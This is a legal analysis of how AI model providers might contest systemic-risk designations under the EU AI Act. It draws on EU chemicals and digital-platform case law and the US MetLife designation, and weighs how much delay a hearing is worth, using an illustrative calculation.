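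The arguments for applying the precautionary principle seem stronger to the extent that a designation protects health or safety. The EU courts have described precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers public health, safety and the environment, so it can apply even if a statute doesn't mention it. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, which makes little sense if the Commission has to wait for proof. The Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, both of which a risk assessment under *Pfizer* has to examine. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, although they note that neither its impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines offer a method for calculating risk. Several large providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice whose safety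 chapter recognises the precautionary principle for systemic risks that science can't yet assess completely. The code is voluntary and can't change the meaning of Article 51, but it would be awkward for a signatory to argue that the principle is irrelevant to systemic risk.

Even if the precautionary principle applies, it should help the Commission only with showing that a model's abilities could lead to harm. Suppose tests show that a model finds flaws in hospital software about as often as the leading models do. The Commission wouldn't have to wait for an attack on a hospital, or prove that criminals were planning one. But it would still need the tests, because the AI Office can find out in a few weeks whether a model matches the leading ones, and uncertainty that an authority could easily have removed is a poor reason to designate a model without testing it. If the Commission designated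 a model because it "might" have dangerous abilities that nobody had tried to measure, it would be relying on conjecture.

The precautionary principle is also harder to invoke for some of the other harms in the Act's definition. A court used to cases about antibiotics will readily accept it for pathogens, but applying it to a chatbot's gradual influence on political opinion would extend it considerably.

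### Coal-tar pitch and the solubility error

Coal-tar pitch, the thick black residue from distilling coal tar, is used mainly in electrodes for smelting aluminium. In 2013 the Commission classified it as very toxic to aquatic life. Producers from several countries sued, and the case, *Bilbaína de Alquitranes*, is one of the clearest examples of a regulator losing in court because of flaws in its scientific assessment.

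The Commission had used the summation method, which estimates the toxicity of a mixture from its ingredients. An assessor multiplies each very toxic ingredient's share of the mixture by a factor that reflects how toxic the ingredient is, then adds the results. If the total exceeds 25 percent, the mixture goes into the most toxic category, according to the law firm Krogerus (2016). An ingredient that makes up 0.5 percent of a mixture and has a factor of 100 contributes 50 percent, which is enough by itself to exceed the threshold.

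The method works only if the ingredients reach the water where the animals live. The 16 toxic compounds that the Commission counted made up about 9.2 percent of the pitch, and the calculation was based on the assumption that all of them dissolved. But according to the scientific opinion behind the classification, at most 0.0014 percent of the pitch dissolves. The calculation therefore overstated the dissolved share by a factor of more than 6,500. The General Court (2015) found a manifest error and annulled the classification for aquatic toxicity.

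The Commission appealed, arguing in essence that it had followed the prescribed method, which doesn't include solubility among its inputs. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) dismissed the appeal. An authority's duty to act diligently means it has to consider a relevant property even when the prescribed method omits it.

By analogy, considering all seven criteria in Annex XIII wouldn't protect a designation if the Commission ignored another obviously important factor. Suppose the AI Office fine-tunes a model using its weights and discovers that it can then plan cyberattacks. Users of the public version can't reach this capability because the provider has never released the weights. The capability is in the model much as the toxic compounds are in the pitch. The Commission could still count it, since someone might steal the weights or the provider might publish them later, but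 it would have to discuss how others could gain access to the capability.

### Titanium dioxide and the density error

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint and many other products. The French food and environmental safety agency proposed classifying it in 2016, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025). In 2019 the Commission classified certain powders as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The decisive evidence was a study in which rats breathed in very fine titanium dioxide for up to two years, and some developed lung tumours.

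A rat's lungs can clear only so much dust. Beyond that point, the sheer quantity of dust may cause tumours, which then reveal little about the substance, so the Risk Assessment Committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had to estimate how overloaded the lungs had been. It converted the mass of the dust into a volume using the density of the individual particles, 4.3 grams per cubic centimetre. But such fine particles form clumps, which are less dense because they contain empty space. If the clumps had half the density of the particles, 4.3 milligrams would fill two cubic millimetres of lung instead of one. Because the committee left out the clumping, it underestimated the overload and had too much confidence in the study.

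The General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 in *CWS Powder Coatings*. Bergeson and Hutton's *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling* (2025) reports that France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the court had exceeded the limits of judicial review. In February 2025, Advocate General Ćapeta recommended setting the judgment aside, according to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*.

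On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. The trade magazine European Coatings reports that the Court found the General Court had gone too far in places, but agreed that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it evaluated the key study. The judges could fault the committee for ignoring the clumps, but they could not replace its scientific assessment with their own.

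The General Court had given a second reason, which may interest AI providers more. It read the legislation as allowing a carcinogen classification only for substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, and thought that harm from an accumulation of small particles didn't qualify. pinfa's *Classification of TiO2 powder annulled* notes that the Court of Justice left this point open. A provider could build on the General Court's reasoning to object that browsers and code interpreters are not part of its model. The comparison is loose, because Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider a model's tools, and the chemicals rules have no similar requirement.

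### Bisphenol A, where the regulator won

*PlasticsEurope v ECHA* may be the most useful chemicals case for the Commission, because the provision at issue, Article 57 of REACH, resembles Article 51 of the AI Act. Article 57 lists several kinds of dangerous substance, such as those that cause cancer or persist in the environment. Point (f) adds any other substance for which there is "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" that give rise to "an equivalent level of concern", which regulators decide case by case. Article 51 likewise defines one class of models and provides a second route for models judged equivalent to it.

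Bisphenol A is a chemical used to make hard plastics and resins. ECHA had already listed it as harmful to human reproduction and as a disruptor of human hormones. In January 2018, based on studies of fish and amphibians, the agency added that it disrupted the hormones of wildlife and that this too was of equivalent concern. PlasticsEurope, the industry's trade association, objected that ECHA had relied on exploratory studies that didn't follow standard protocols and had given too little weight to studies with contrary findings.

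The General Court dismissed the action, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 9 March 2023. ECHA was entitled to combine studies of different quality and decide how much weight to give each one. In the bisphenol A litigation, the General Court held that a complaint about a neglected study succeeds only if the agency wrongly disregarded the study altogether and taking it into account would change the overall picture so much that the decision would no longer be plausible.

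The three chemicals cases are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. In one, ECHA had considered the unfavourable studies and explained its view of them. In the pitch and pigment cases, the authorities had left a physical fact out of a calculation that depended on it. Judges can recognise such an omission without expertise in chemistry, but they would need that expertise to decide whether an exploratory study of fish deserved more weight than a standard one.

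This favours a Commission that reports the results that weaken its case. If a model matched the leaders in programming but fell behind in science, a provider that argued only that the results should be weighed differently would be in PlasticsEurope's position. The parallel with REACH is incomplete. Article 57(f) requires evidence of probable serious effects, which Article 51(1)(b) doesn't, so ECHA had to prove something that the Commission may not have to. But ECHA could compare levels of concern, which leaves plenty of room for judgment, whereas the Commission has to compare capabilities, which a provider can measure again.

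### What Meta won in June 2026

The General Court's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) concerns two Meta services, Messenger and Marketplace, which the Commission had listed in its 2023 gatekeeper designation under the DMA. The case does not concern Meta's AI models. Pinsent Masons' *Court gives guidance on EU Digital Markets Act ‘gatekeeper’ designations* points out that Meta did not dispute that it was a gatekeeper. Meta objected to the listing of these two services because each listed service brings its own obligations.

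The judges rejected Meta's challenge on Messenger. They agreed that it was a separate service from Facebook because it had its own apps, people could use it independently, and Meta promoted tools that let businesses talk to customers there. But they annulled the part of the decision that listed Marketplace because of two errors.

The first was an error of law about which period the Commission had to consider. To count as an online intermediation service under the DMA, Marketplace had to allow businesses to offer goods to consumers. The Commission wrote in its decision that it had to judge this on information from 2020 to 2022, so changes that Meta made in 2023 were irrelevant. But the DMA sets that three-year period for the numerical thresholds, not for deciding what kind of service something is. The ordinary rule therefore applied, and the Commission had to consider the facts as they stood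 on the day of its decision. By the time of the hearing, the Commission had abandoned its original position.

That error alone might not have been enough, because the Commission said it had considered the 2023 changes anyway. The judges therefore looked at what the Commission had written about those changes and found the second error, which was that it had given inadequate reasons.

Marketplace had no official register of business users, so the Commission had taken a measure from Meta's internal systems. It counted "power sellers", people who posted at least 28 listings in a month, with at least 80 percent of them in the same category. More than 100,000 users met that description in each year from 2020 to 2022. On 31 July 2023, Meta limited users to 20 listings a month in any category, and to five for vehicles or property, so nobody could qualify as a power seller any more.

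Meta announced the limits in its notification on 3 July and confirmed on 3 August that they were in place. In its decision of 5 September, the Commission still described them as "future limitations" and said only that someone with 20 listings "could still be considered" a business user, depending on the facts. The General Court called this reasoning vague and hypothetical. In court the Commission pointed out that 20 listings a month still made 240 a year, and that a single listing could offer many items. These points are sensible, but the Commission had not included them in its decision.

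The judges held that the Commission had chosen a way of counting Marketplace's business users, learned that the count had fallen to zero, and failed to explain why this didn't matter. They did not hold that Marketplace had no business users. An AI provider could use the same argument if it changed its model shortly before the decision. Suppose the Commission relies mainly on a test of cyberattack skills, and a month before the decision the provider replaces the model with a retrained version that does badly on that test. The Commission might reply that users can easily restore the lost skills, or that the old version is still in circulation, but it would have to say so in the decision and produce some evidence.

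Meta's victory had little practical effect, because the Commission had already taken Marketplace off the list in April 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Chicken or Egg Dilemma* suggests that Meta might now claim damages, because it redesigned parts of the service to comply with rules that should not have applied. The pitch producers brought such a claim after their own victory, but the General Court rejected it in *Bilbaína de Alquitranes, SA v European Commission* (2020), because an error can be manifest enough for annulment and still be excusable when the rules are complicated.

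The time limit for an appeal would have expired about 13 August. On the day of the ruling, a Meta spokesperson told RTÉ that it was reviewing the finding on Messenger and would consider its options. Some weeks later, Pinsent Masons wrote that it remained to be seen whether anyone would appeal. No appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the judgment may well be final.

### Four possible flaws in an AI designation

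The predictions below apply the judgments on mergers, chemicals and platforms by analogy, and assume that the hearing was fair and the decision has no other flaws.

A court would probably annul a designation if problems from a decisive test had leaked into the model's training data and the Commission ignored signs of this. Suppose a test has 500 problems and the designated model saw 150 of them in training. It solves 135 of those and 175 of the other 350, or 62 percent overall. The weakest of the leading models saw none of the problems and solves 61 percent of each group. The two models look equivalent on the full test, but on the 350 problems that neither had seen, the designated model scores 50 percent, 11 points lower than the other. If the Commission reported only the full-test scores, it would make much the same mistake as the committee that ignored the clumping of titanium dioxide.

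The error would make no difference if the Commission had other evidence that supported the designation by itself, such as a second test on problems written after training ended. The judges may also be slower to find the Commission careless if the provider, which knows its training data better than anyone, recognised the leaked problems at the hearing and said nothing.

Leaving out one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII is an error of law, so the Commission can't defend the omission by appealing to its technical discretion. In *Bilbaína*, the judges insisted on a factor that the assessment method didn't mention, so a criterion that legislators wrote into the annex should get at least as much attention.

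As in *Meta* and *Bytedance*, an error such as omitting a criterion leads to annulment only if it could have changed the outcome. If the Commission failed to consider modalities, and the model handles text and images just as the leading models do, the court would probably let the decision stand. If it failed to consider end-users, and the model has only 900, annulment is likely. The low number might have changed the result of an overall assessment that has no fixed weights, and the judges can't carry out that assessment in the Commission's place. The Commission's lawyers would no doubt argue that it would have designated the model anyway. That argument would face the same difficulty as with the 240 listings, unless the decision itself explained why the capabilities were sufficient without evidence of reach.

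An estimate of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of three. If officials count two abandoned training runs as well as the successful one, and all three were equally long, their estimate will be three times the correct figure. The consequences depend almost entirely on where the threshold of 10^25 operations lies relative to the correct and mistaken figures.

If a model's true training compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP but is estimated at 1.2 × 10^25, and the Commission designates the model as one that the provider failed to notify, the Commission has relied on a presumption that didn't apply. The court would almost certainly annul the decision. The Commission couldn't defend it by arguing in court that the model would also have qualified under Annex XIII, because that is a different assessment, which the Commission never made.

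In a qualitative designation, the true compute figure and the Commission's mistaken one will usually both be below the threshold, say 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24. Annulment is then unlikely if the decision rests on test results and treats compute as minor evidence or as a point against designation. It becomes a real possibility if the test results were close and the Commission stressed that the model had reached 90 percent of the threshold when the true share was 30 percent. A provider that intends to rely on such an error should correct the figure at the hearing.

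A court is unlikely to annul a designation only because it relies on a single evaluator. The AI Act doesn't require a second evaluation, and the reliability of evidence depends on how the evaluator produced it. The titanium dioxide classification relied heavily on one study of rats, and the regulator lost because its committee had made an error in interpreting that study.

Relying on one evaluator makes every other flaw more serious, because the decision has no other support if the evaluation fails. The provider would look for weaknesses in the evaluator's expertise or independence and commission its own tests. If those results were a few points lower, the Commission could prefer its evaluator's result and explain why. If the difference were much larger, it would have to look for the cause before deciding. A second team could repeat a tenth of the tasks at little cost, and the Commission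 would then know before the hearing whether its main result could be reproduced.

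## Whether the right to contest slows or weakens designation

The right to contest could hinder designation in three ways. A hearing delays the decision. If the provider sues, a judge might suspend its duties. And officials who expect a lawsuit might designate only the models whose designation is easiest to defend, or none at all.

If procedures with a hearing took much longer than similar ones without, that would be evidence of delay. Suspensions would appear in court orders. Caution among officials is the hardest effect to detect, because a designation they never attempted leaves no record. Signs of it would include a drop in designations after a defeat in court, internal papers showing that officials gave up a well-supported case for fear of losing, or a regulator that acts only when a numerical threshold decides the question.

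The AI Act provides no evidence yet on whether the right to contest slows or weakens designation, since the Commission doesn't seem to have made a qualitative designation. The best European evidence comes from the DMA and the DSA.

### Nine challenges to platform designations

The table lists nine challenges. Its dates for Meta and Apple come from two press releases, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026) and its *Judgment of the General Court in Joined Cases T-1079/23, T-1080/23* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *General Court of European Union dismissed Zalando’s appeal against designation* and *General Court dismissed Apple’s challenges to gatekeeper designation* give the dates when Zalando and Apple sued. Meta's case number falls between ByteDance's and Apple's, so Meta must have sued at about the same time as they did. The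 filing dates for Pornhub, XVideos and XNXX are estimates based on the time limit for suing.

| Company and service | Designation | Action | General Court judgment | Outcome | Appeal | Did the duties apply meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, TikTok (DMA) | 5 Sept 2023 | 16 Nov 2023 | 17 July 2024, after 8 months | Dismissed | Sept 2024, pending | Yes |
| Meta, Messenger and Marketplace (DMA) | 5 Sept 2023 | Nov 2023 | 3 June 2026, after 31 months | Annulled for Marketplace only | None reported | Yes, for Marketplace until April 2025 |
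| Apple, App Store and iOS (DMA) | 5 Sept 2023 | 16 Nov 2023 | 8 July 2026, after 32 months | Dismissed | Unclear | Yes |
| Zalando (DSA) | 25 April 2023 | 27 June 2023 | 3 Sept 2025, after 26 months | Dismissed | Pending | Yes |
| Amazon Store (DSA) | 25 April 2023 | 5 July 2023 | 19 Nov 2025, after 28 months | Dismissed | Both sides, pending | Yes, except the advertising archive for six months |
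| Technius, Stripchat (DSA) | 20 Dec 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 14 Oct 2026, after 31 months | Dismissed | Possible until late December | Yes, until the Commission ended the designation in 2025 |
| Aylo, Pornhub (DSA) | 20 Dec 2023 | About March 2024 | Pending | | | Yes |
| WebGroup, XVideos (DSA) | 20 Dec 2023 | About March 2024 | Pending | | | Yes |
| NKL Associates, XNXX (DSA) | July 2024 | About Sept 2024 | Pending | | | Yes |

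The Commission has won five of the six decided cases outright and lost part of the sixth. It called the effect of that loss "limited", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026).

Apart from ByteDance's, which the General Court expedited, these cases took about 30 months on average. That is longer than the average for all cases the court closed in 2025, which was 18.9 months, or 16 if 404 nearly identical pension cases count as one, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial activities*. Pornhub's operator told the judges in November 2025 that the Commission had relied on flawed data, according to Brandstätter (2025), *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status*. Eleven months later, Peers still listed the case as pending.

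Appeals add more time. ByteDance appealed in September 2024, and the Court of Justice didn't hear the case until May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026).

But the wait has hardly slowed the Commission, because the duties nearly always applied in the meantime. The only suspension in the table, which Amazon won for its advertising archive, lasted from September 2023 to March 2024. Pornhub's attempt to get one finally failed in September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission also kept enforcing the DSA against companies that were suing it. In March 2026, after a ten-month investigation, it charged Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos with failing to assess the risks to children properly, according to The Star's *Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX, XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines* (2026). All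 four had challenges to their designations pending at the time.

Slow courts have harmed companies more than they have harmed the Commission. Meta's gatekeeper duties for Marketplace began in March 2024 and ended in April 2025, so it complied for about 13 months with duties based on an unlawful decision. The court ruled the decision unlawful 14 months after those duties had ended.

This record is weaker evidence about qualitative designation than the number of cases suggests, because all nine designations depended mainly on numerical thresholds. The companies argued about how to count users or whether they were an exception, or, like Amazon, attacked the threshold itself. Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a case-law project at Columbia University, reports that the General Court found no manifest error in the criteria that legislators had chosen for the DSA. A provider below the compute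 threshold would be contesting a qualitative judgment. The one defeat over Marketplace is a warning for the Commission because it concerned whether the service still connected businesses with consumers after Meta had changed it, which the Commission couldn't settle by counting.

### How much time a hearing takes

The Commission designated Meta under the DMA on 5 September 2023, about nine weeks after receiving the company's notification on 3 July. In that time it also considered and rejected Meta's arguments for an exception. On 5 September it also opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services, which it closed on 12 February 2024, after a little over five months. A parallel investigation into iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, took almost eight months. Because iPadOS was below the threshold for end users, its designation in April 2024 is the nearest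 DMA equivalent of a qualitative designation.

Under the DMA, an assessment on qualitative grounds took at least twice as long as one based on thresholds. Little of the difference is due to the right to be heard. The minimum period for comments is 14 days, and the rest of the time went mostly into collecting and analysing evidence, which a careful authority would have to do even if the company had no right to reply. For an AI model, too, the evaluation will probably take longer than the hearing.

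### Has litigation made the Commission cautious?

The right to contest clearly does not slow or weaken designation under the DSA. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which brought the number of companies with designated services to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. At least six challenges to earlier designations were pending at the time. But the DSA requires the Commission to designate services above its threshold, so the Commission has less room to be cautious than it does under Article 52(4) of the AI Act.

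The iPadOS decision shows that the Commission will sometimes use a discretionary power against a company that is already suing it, but one decision is limited evidence. The lack of qualitative AI designations isn't yet evidence that the Commission is being cautious either, because it has had its full investigative powers only since August 2026. The best-known example of a regulator that retreated after losing in court is American.

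### MetLife

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a financial company that isn't a bank for supervision by the Federal Reserve if its distress "could pose a threat" to US financial stability. The Dodd-Frank Act lists ten factors that the Council must consider, such as debt, size and connections to other firms. Like the Commission under Annex XIII, the Council has to predict harm from an incomplete and unweighted list.

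The US Financial Stability Oversight Council told MetLife, the largest US life insurer, on 16 July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. Over the following year, Council staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. The Council held a hearing in November 2014 and voted 9 to 1 for designation on 18 December, 17 months after the first notice. Its written explanation was about 300 pages long.

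MetLife sued on 13 January 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported the company in court. The federal judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016 in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. She applied a deferential standard, asking only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", and found that it was on two grounds.

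- **Unexplained departures from the Council's own guidance.** In 2012 the Council had sorted the statutory factors into six categories and written that three of them measured how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences. The guidance had also defined a threat as an impairment severe enough to cause significant damage to the broader economy, and the Council didn't hold itself to that definition either. It was free to change its approach, but it insisted that it had changed nothing.
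- **Refusal to consider costs.** The Council counted the benefits of designating MetLife and left out the cost to the company. Collyer relied here on *Michigan v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2015, six months after the designation.

The Council lost despite a generous procedure, and a shorter one would have been no more vulnerable on these points. The Council could have dealt with the guidance in a few pages, by applying its own definitions or by admitting that it was changing them and explaining why. The ground on costs was harder to foresee, and litigation always carries some such risk because a court can develop the law after the authority has decided.

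An EU court wouldn't follow an American judgment, but a provider could base both arguments on EU law. The first would rest on the competition cases about published guidelines. The second would rest on the principle of proportionality, under which the provider could question whether the burden of Article 55 was worth imposing. The Commission can answer both arguments in its reasons for the designation.

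### The ruling or the politics?

The government promised to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016), and did so, but it dropped the appeal in January 2018, under a new president. By then the Council had begun to rescind its other designations. It rescinded those of GE Capital, AIG and Prudential, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School publication, and no company has remained designated under this power since October 2018.

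The Council has also rewritten its guidance repeatedly. It describes the changes in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

| Date | What the Council did |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Put risky activities ahead of individual companies, and required a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of how likely distress was |
| November 2023 | Removed the estimate of likelihood and the cost-benefit requirement, and lowered the standard for a threat |
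| March 2026 | Proposed to return to most of the 2019 approach |

The 2019 version looks like a response to the judgment, since its two new analyses address the two grounds on which the Council had lost. The 2026 proposal has the support of Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and earlier worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

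Even so, politics probably explains more of the retreat than the ruling does. GE Capital lost its status in June 2016, under the administration that had designated it, because it had sold much of its business. Officials who wanted less of this kind of regulation removed AIG and Prudential. The guidance then changed with the party in power. In 2023 the Council dropped both analyses although the *MetLife* judgment still stood, which it probably would not have done if it had felt bound by the ruling. The latest proposal, which no court ordered, would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation", according to the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026).

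The Council doesn't appear to have designated any company under the 2023 guidance. That could reflect caution, but the guidance was in force for only about 14 months before the administration changed, less time than the MetLife procedure took.

The judgment removed one designation and gave opponents of the others a respectable argument. A regulator that wanted to keep its power could have pursued the appeal or designated MetLife again with better reasons. If the Commission loses in court, it will have the same choice, and its response will depend on whether EU governments and the Commission's leadership still want these rules enforced.

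### Acting first and explaining later

The US government recently acted against an AI developer's models quickly and with very little procedure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 Lawfare article on what it calls a "de facto" licensing system discusses both this and OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had presented the government's access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

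The episode lasted 19 days, two days less than the Commission gives a company to answer preliminary findings in a fining case. If the models were dangerous, those days may have mattered a great deal. But withdrawal is a much more severe measure than designation, which leaves the model on the market. An authority that can withdraw a model without a hearing can also do so by mistake, and other providers learn little from such an order about what would trigger the next one.

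Because an EU designation applies before any court examines it, the EU comparison is between acting at once and acting after a hearing of two or three weeks, not between 19 days and 30 months.

### Court time and model time

Technius sued over Stripchat on 29 February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 four days later, and Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 before the case was half over. If the Commission had designated Claude 3 that spring and Anthropic had sued, a judgment after 30 months would have concerned a model that few people still used.

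Slow courts therefore give an AI provider less protection than they give a platform. TikTok is still running the same platform after three years, so a victory would free it from duties it still has. A provider that has replaced its model by the time it wins would gain a precedent, protection from fines and perhaps a claim for damages.

Suspension matters more for the same reason. If a judge suspended a designation until judgment, the provider might avoid the duties for the model's entire commercial life, which would have the same practical effect as winning the case. The Commission should make this point when the judge weighs the competing interests. The provider can reply that without a suspension it will have carried the full burden of the duties before the court decides whether the designation was lawful.

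Delay before the decision also matters more when providers replace models quickly. If a provider replaces a model after six months, a seven-week procedure takes up 27 percent of the model's time on the market. The Commission could save some time on the successor by reusing its tests and much of its reasoning.

### When a hearing is worth its delay

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. A hearing has a benefit, because it stops some wrong designations, and a cost, because it postpones the correct ones. It is worth holding if

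p × q × W > (1 − p) × h × T

where p is the chance that the planned designation is wrong, q is the share of wrong designations that the hearing would catch, W is the cost of a wrong designation, h is the expected harm from each week in which a model that should be in the class stays outside it, and T is the length of the hearing in weeks.

Suppose p is 20 percent. A wrong designation costs a laboratory €2.5 million a year for two years, and the dispute costs another €1 million, so W is €6 million. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of contributing to an incident that costs €5 billion, and that the duties in Article 55 would prevent a fifth of such incidents. Then h is 0.0001 × €5 billion × 0.2 = €100,000 a week. Longer hearings catch more mistakes, but each additional week catches fewer than the week before.

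| Length of hearing | Wrong designations caught | Expected saving | Expected cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 35% | €420,000 | €160,000 | €260,000 |
| 3 weeks | 45% | €540,000 | €240,000 | €300,000 |
| 7 weeks | 60% | €720,000 | €560,000 | €160,000 |
| 26 weeks | 75% | €900,000 | €2,080,000 | −€1,180,000 |

A hearing can also lead to the opposite error, in which the provider persuades the Commission not to designate a model that should be designated. If that happens in 2 percent of the cases where designation would be right, and the model then stays outside the class for 50 weeks, the expected cost is 0.8 × 0.02 × €5 million = €80,000. Three weeks is still the best choice after subtracting this amount from every row.

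If the evidence is weaker and p is 40 percent, a seven-week hearing has a net benefit of €1.02 million, compared with €900,000 for a three-week hearing, before allowing for dropped cases. Contested test results therefore justify a longer hearing.

The result is most sensitive to h. At about €260,000 a week, the benefits of even a two-week hearing only just cover its costs, and above that the Commission would do better to designate the model first and hold the hearing afterwards. That threshold is only 2.6 times the figure assumed here, and nobody knows the weekly chance of a serious AI incident to within that factor. Much of the disagreement about procedure probably comes from different estimates of h. Someone who thinks a particular model could help start a pandemic will put it far higher, while someone who regards that as speculation will put it near zero.

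The Charter requires the Commission to grant a hearing in ordinary cases, even when the calculation shows that the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. The calculation can still help the Commission decide how long the hearing should be and explain why a particular case was urgent.

### Do hearings make decisions better, or easier to accept?

The best evidence that contesting a designation improves it comes from the services that the Commission investigated under the DMA and decided not to designate. Microsoft's Edge browser met the numerical thresholds, so it would have been designated under a rule without exceptions. Microsoft persuaded the Commission that few people used Edge compared with other browsers. The Commission also took into account that Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that Microsoft doesn't fully control, and decided that installing Edge on every Windows computer hadn't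 made it an important gateway. The General Court accepted all of this, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026).

This doesn't prove that the Commission was right not to designate these services. The court held only that the Commission was entitled to reach its view of Edge, and a company with good lawyers can also persuade an authority to abandon a correct decision. But the companies' arguments concerned facts that they knew best, and a provider's knowledge of its own training data and model versions is valuable for the same reason.

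The evidence that a fair procedure leads companies to accept the result is weaker. If it did, they would be less inclined to appeal. ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon all appealed after losing in the General Court, whereas parties appeal about 26 percent of its decisions overall, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Their chances were low, since the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's decision in 24 of the 156 appeals it closed in 2025, about 15 percent. Large platforms may appeal more often simply because they have more money at stake than most litigants.

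Litigation has been more useful for settling what the rules mean. According to InfoEUROPA, Germany, the European Parliament and the Council all supported the Commission in *Technius*. The judgment upheld both the designation and the rules behind it, so the next adult site to face designation has fewer arguments left. The first judgment on a qualitative AI designation would similarly clarify a much less settled provision, so the Commission has reason to choose a strong case for it.

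### Carey's doubt about the concept itself

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the assumption behind all of this, that a designation can be right or wrong. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the AI Act turns the uncertainty about advanced models into a legal category without reducing it. In this account, "systemic risk" stands for what legislators didn't know about these models, and calling it a risk makes it look manageable.

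Carey's argument starts from two features of the rules. Models are compared with the leading models, which keep changing, and Annex XIII doesn't say how to weight its criteria. Lawmakers can revise the thresholds, but always on the basis of past models, so the rules only appear forward-looking. In Carey's view, the predictability that remains is procedural, since companies know who will decide and by what steps, but not what the decision will be. Carey also objects that providers help write the code of practice that gives the concept of systemic risk much of its content. Carey doesn't conclude that the models should go unregulated.

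If this is right, a hearing can do little to make designation more accurate. The provider and the Commission would be arguing about a standard with no fixed content, and the better-resourced side would tend to win. Courts would concentrate on procedure because they would have no clear substantive test to apply.

Carey's criticism is persuasive about risk but less so about capabilities. A standard that changes over time can still give a definite answer on a given day. Two laboratories can test whether a model solves as many problems as the five leading models did in April, even if the answer would be different in October. Contestability works best on the capabilities part of a designation. Carey's criticism largely holds where contestability works worst, which is when the Commission has to judge how much wide use of a mediocre model matters.

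Carey also uses an example from environmental law. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to let small fish escape and so protect stocks. Scientists later questioned this approach because catching only the large fish left a genetically poorer population to breed. The rule had been reasonable when legislators adopted it. A duty to review it later might have helped, whereas a better hearing beforehand would not have. The same applies to a designation based on what the AI Office can measure this year.

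### Making the right to contest cheaper

**An expedited court procedure** got ByteDance a judgment in eight months instead of about 30. Either side can request the procedure, and the Commission should consider requesting it in the first AI case, since it needs the precedent as much as the provider does. The case would have to be narrower, which suits a dispute about the meaning of "equivalent" better than one about a dozen benchmarks. The Commission's lawyers and technical staff would have to prepare a defence in weeks, and the judges would have to put the case ahead of others, with 1,167 already pending at the end of 2025. Even then, a judgment would come about ten months after the designation.

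**A short hearing with a later review** reduces the delay and still allows mistakes to be corrected. The Commission could give the provider 10 working days to respond, designate the model, and review the decision once both sides had repeated the tests. Reassessment under Article 52(5) comes too late for this and isn't guaranteed, so the Commission could promise in the decision itself to review the evidence after, say, three months. Until then, the provider would have to meet the obligations even if the designation was mistaken, and the AI Office would do part of its work twice. The review could also become a formality, since officials are usually reluctant to reverse a decision they have just published.

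Delegated acts could reduce disputes by making the criteria more exact, so that fewer cases depend on an open-ended judgment. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to specify and update Annex XIII by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law. The Commission could set a number of end-users at which it presumes a high impact, or define equivalence as a score within a certain distance of the leading models on tests that it renews every quarter. More exact criteria would matter most if many models needed attention. Carey cites estimates that about 25 models exceeded the compute threshold in 2025 and that 63 had reached 10^24 operations by December 2024. The AI Office couldn't examine dozens of models below the threshold one at a time.

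Delegated acts are slow to adopt. The Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. Several generations of models may appear before a new criterion applies. Exact criteria are also easier to avoid, as Meta's limit on Marketplace listings showed. Each new numerical threshold could also go out of date, as the compute threshold has.

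A relative criterion, such as a distance from the leading models, would stay relevant longer than a fixed one, but someone would have to maintain the tests and keep the questions out of training data. It would also move some of the litigation from individual designations to the criterion itself. Judging by Amazon's case, the Commission would probably find the criterion easier to defend than a series of individual judgments. But a single successful plea of illegality would undermine every designation that relied on the criterion.
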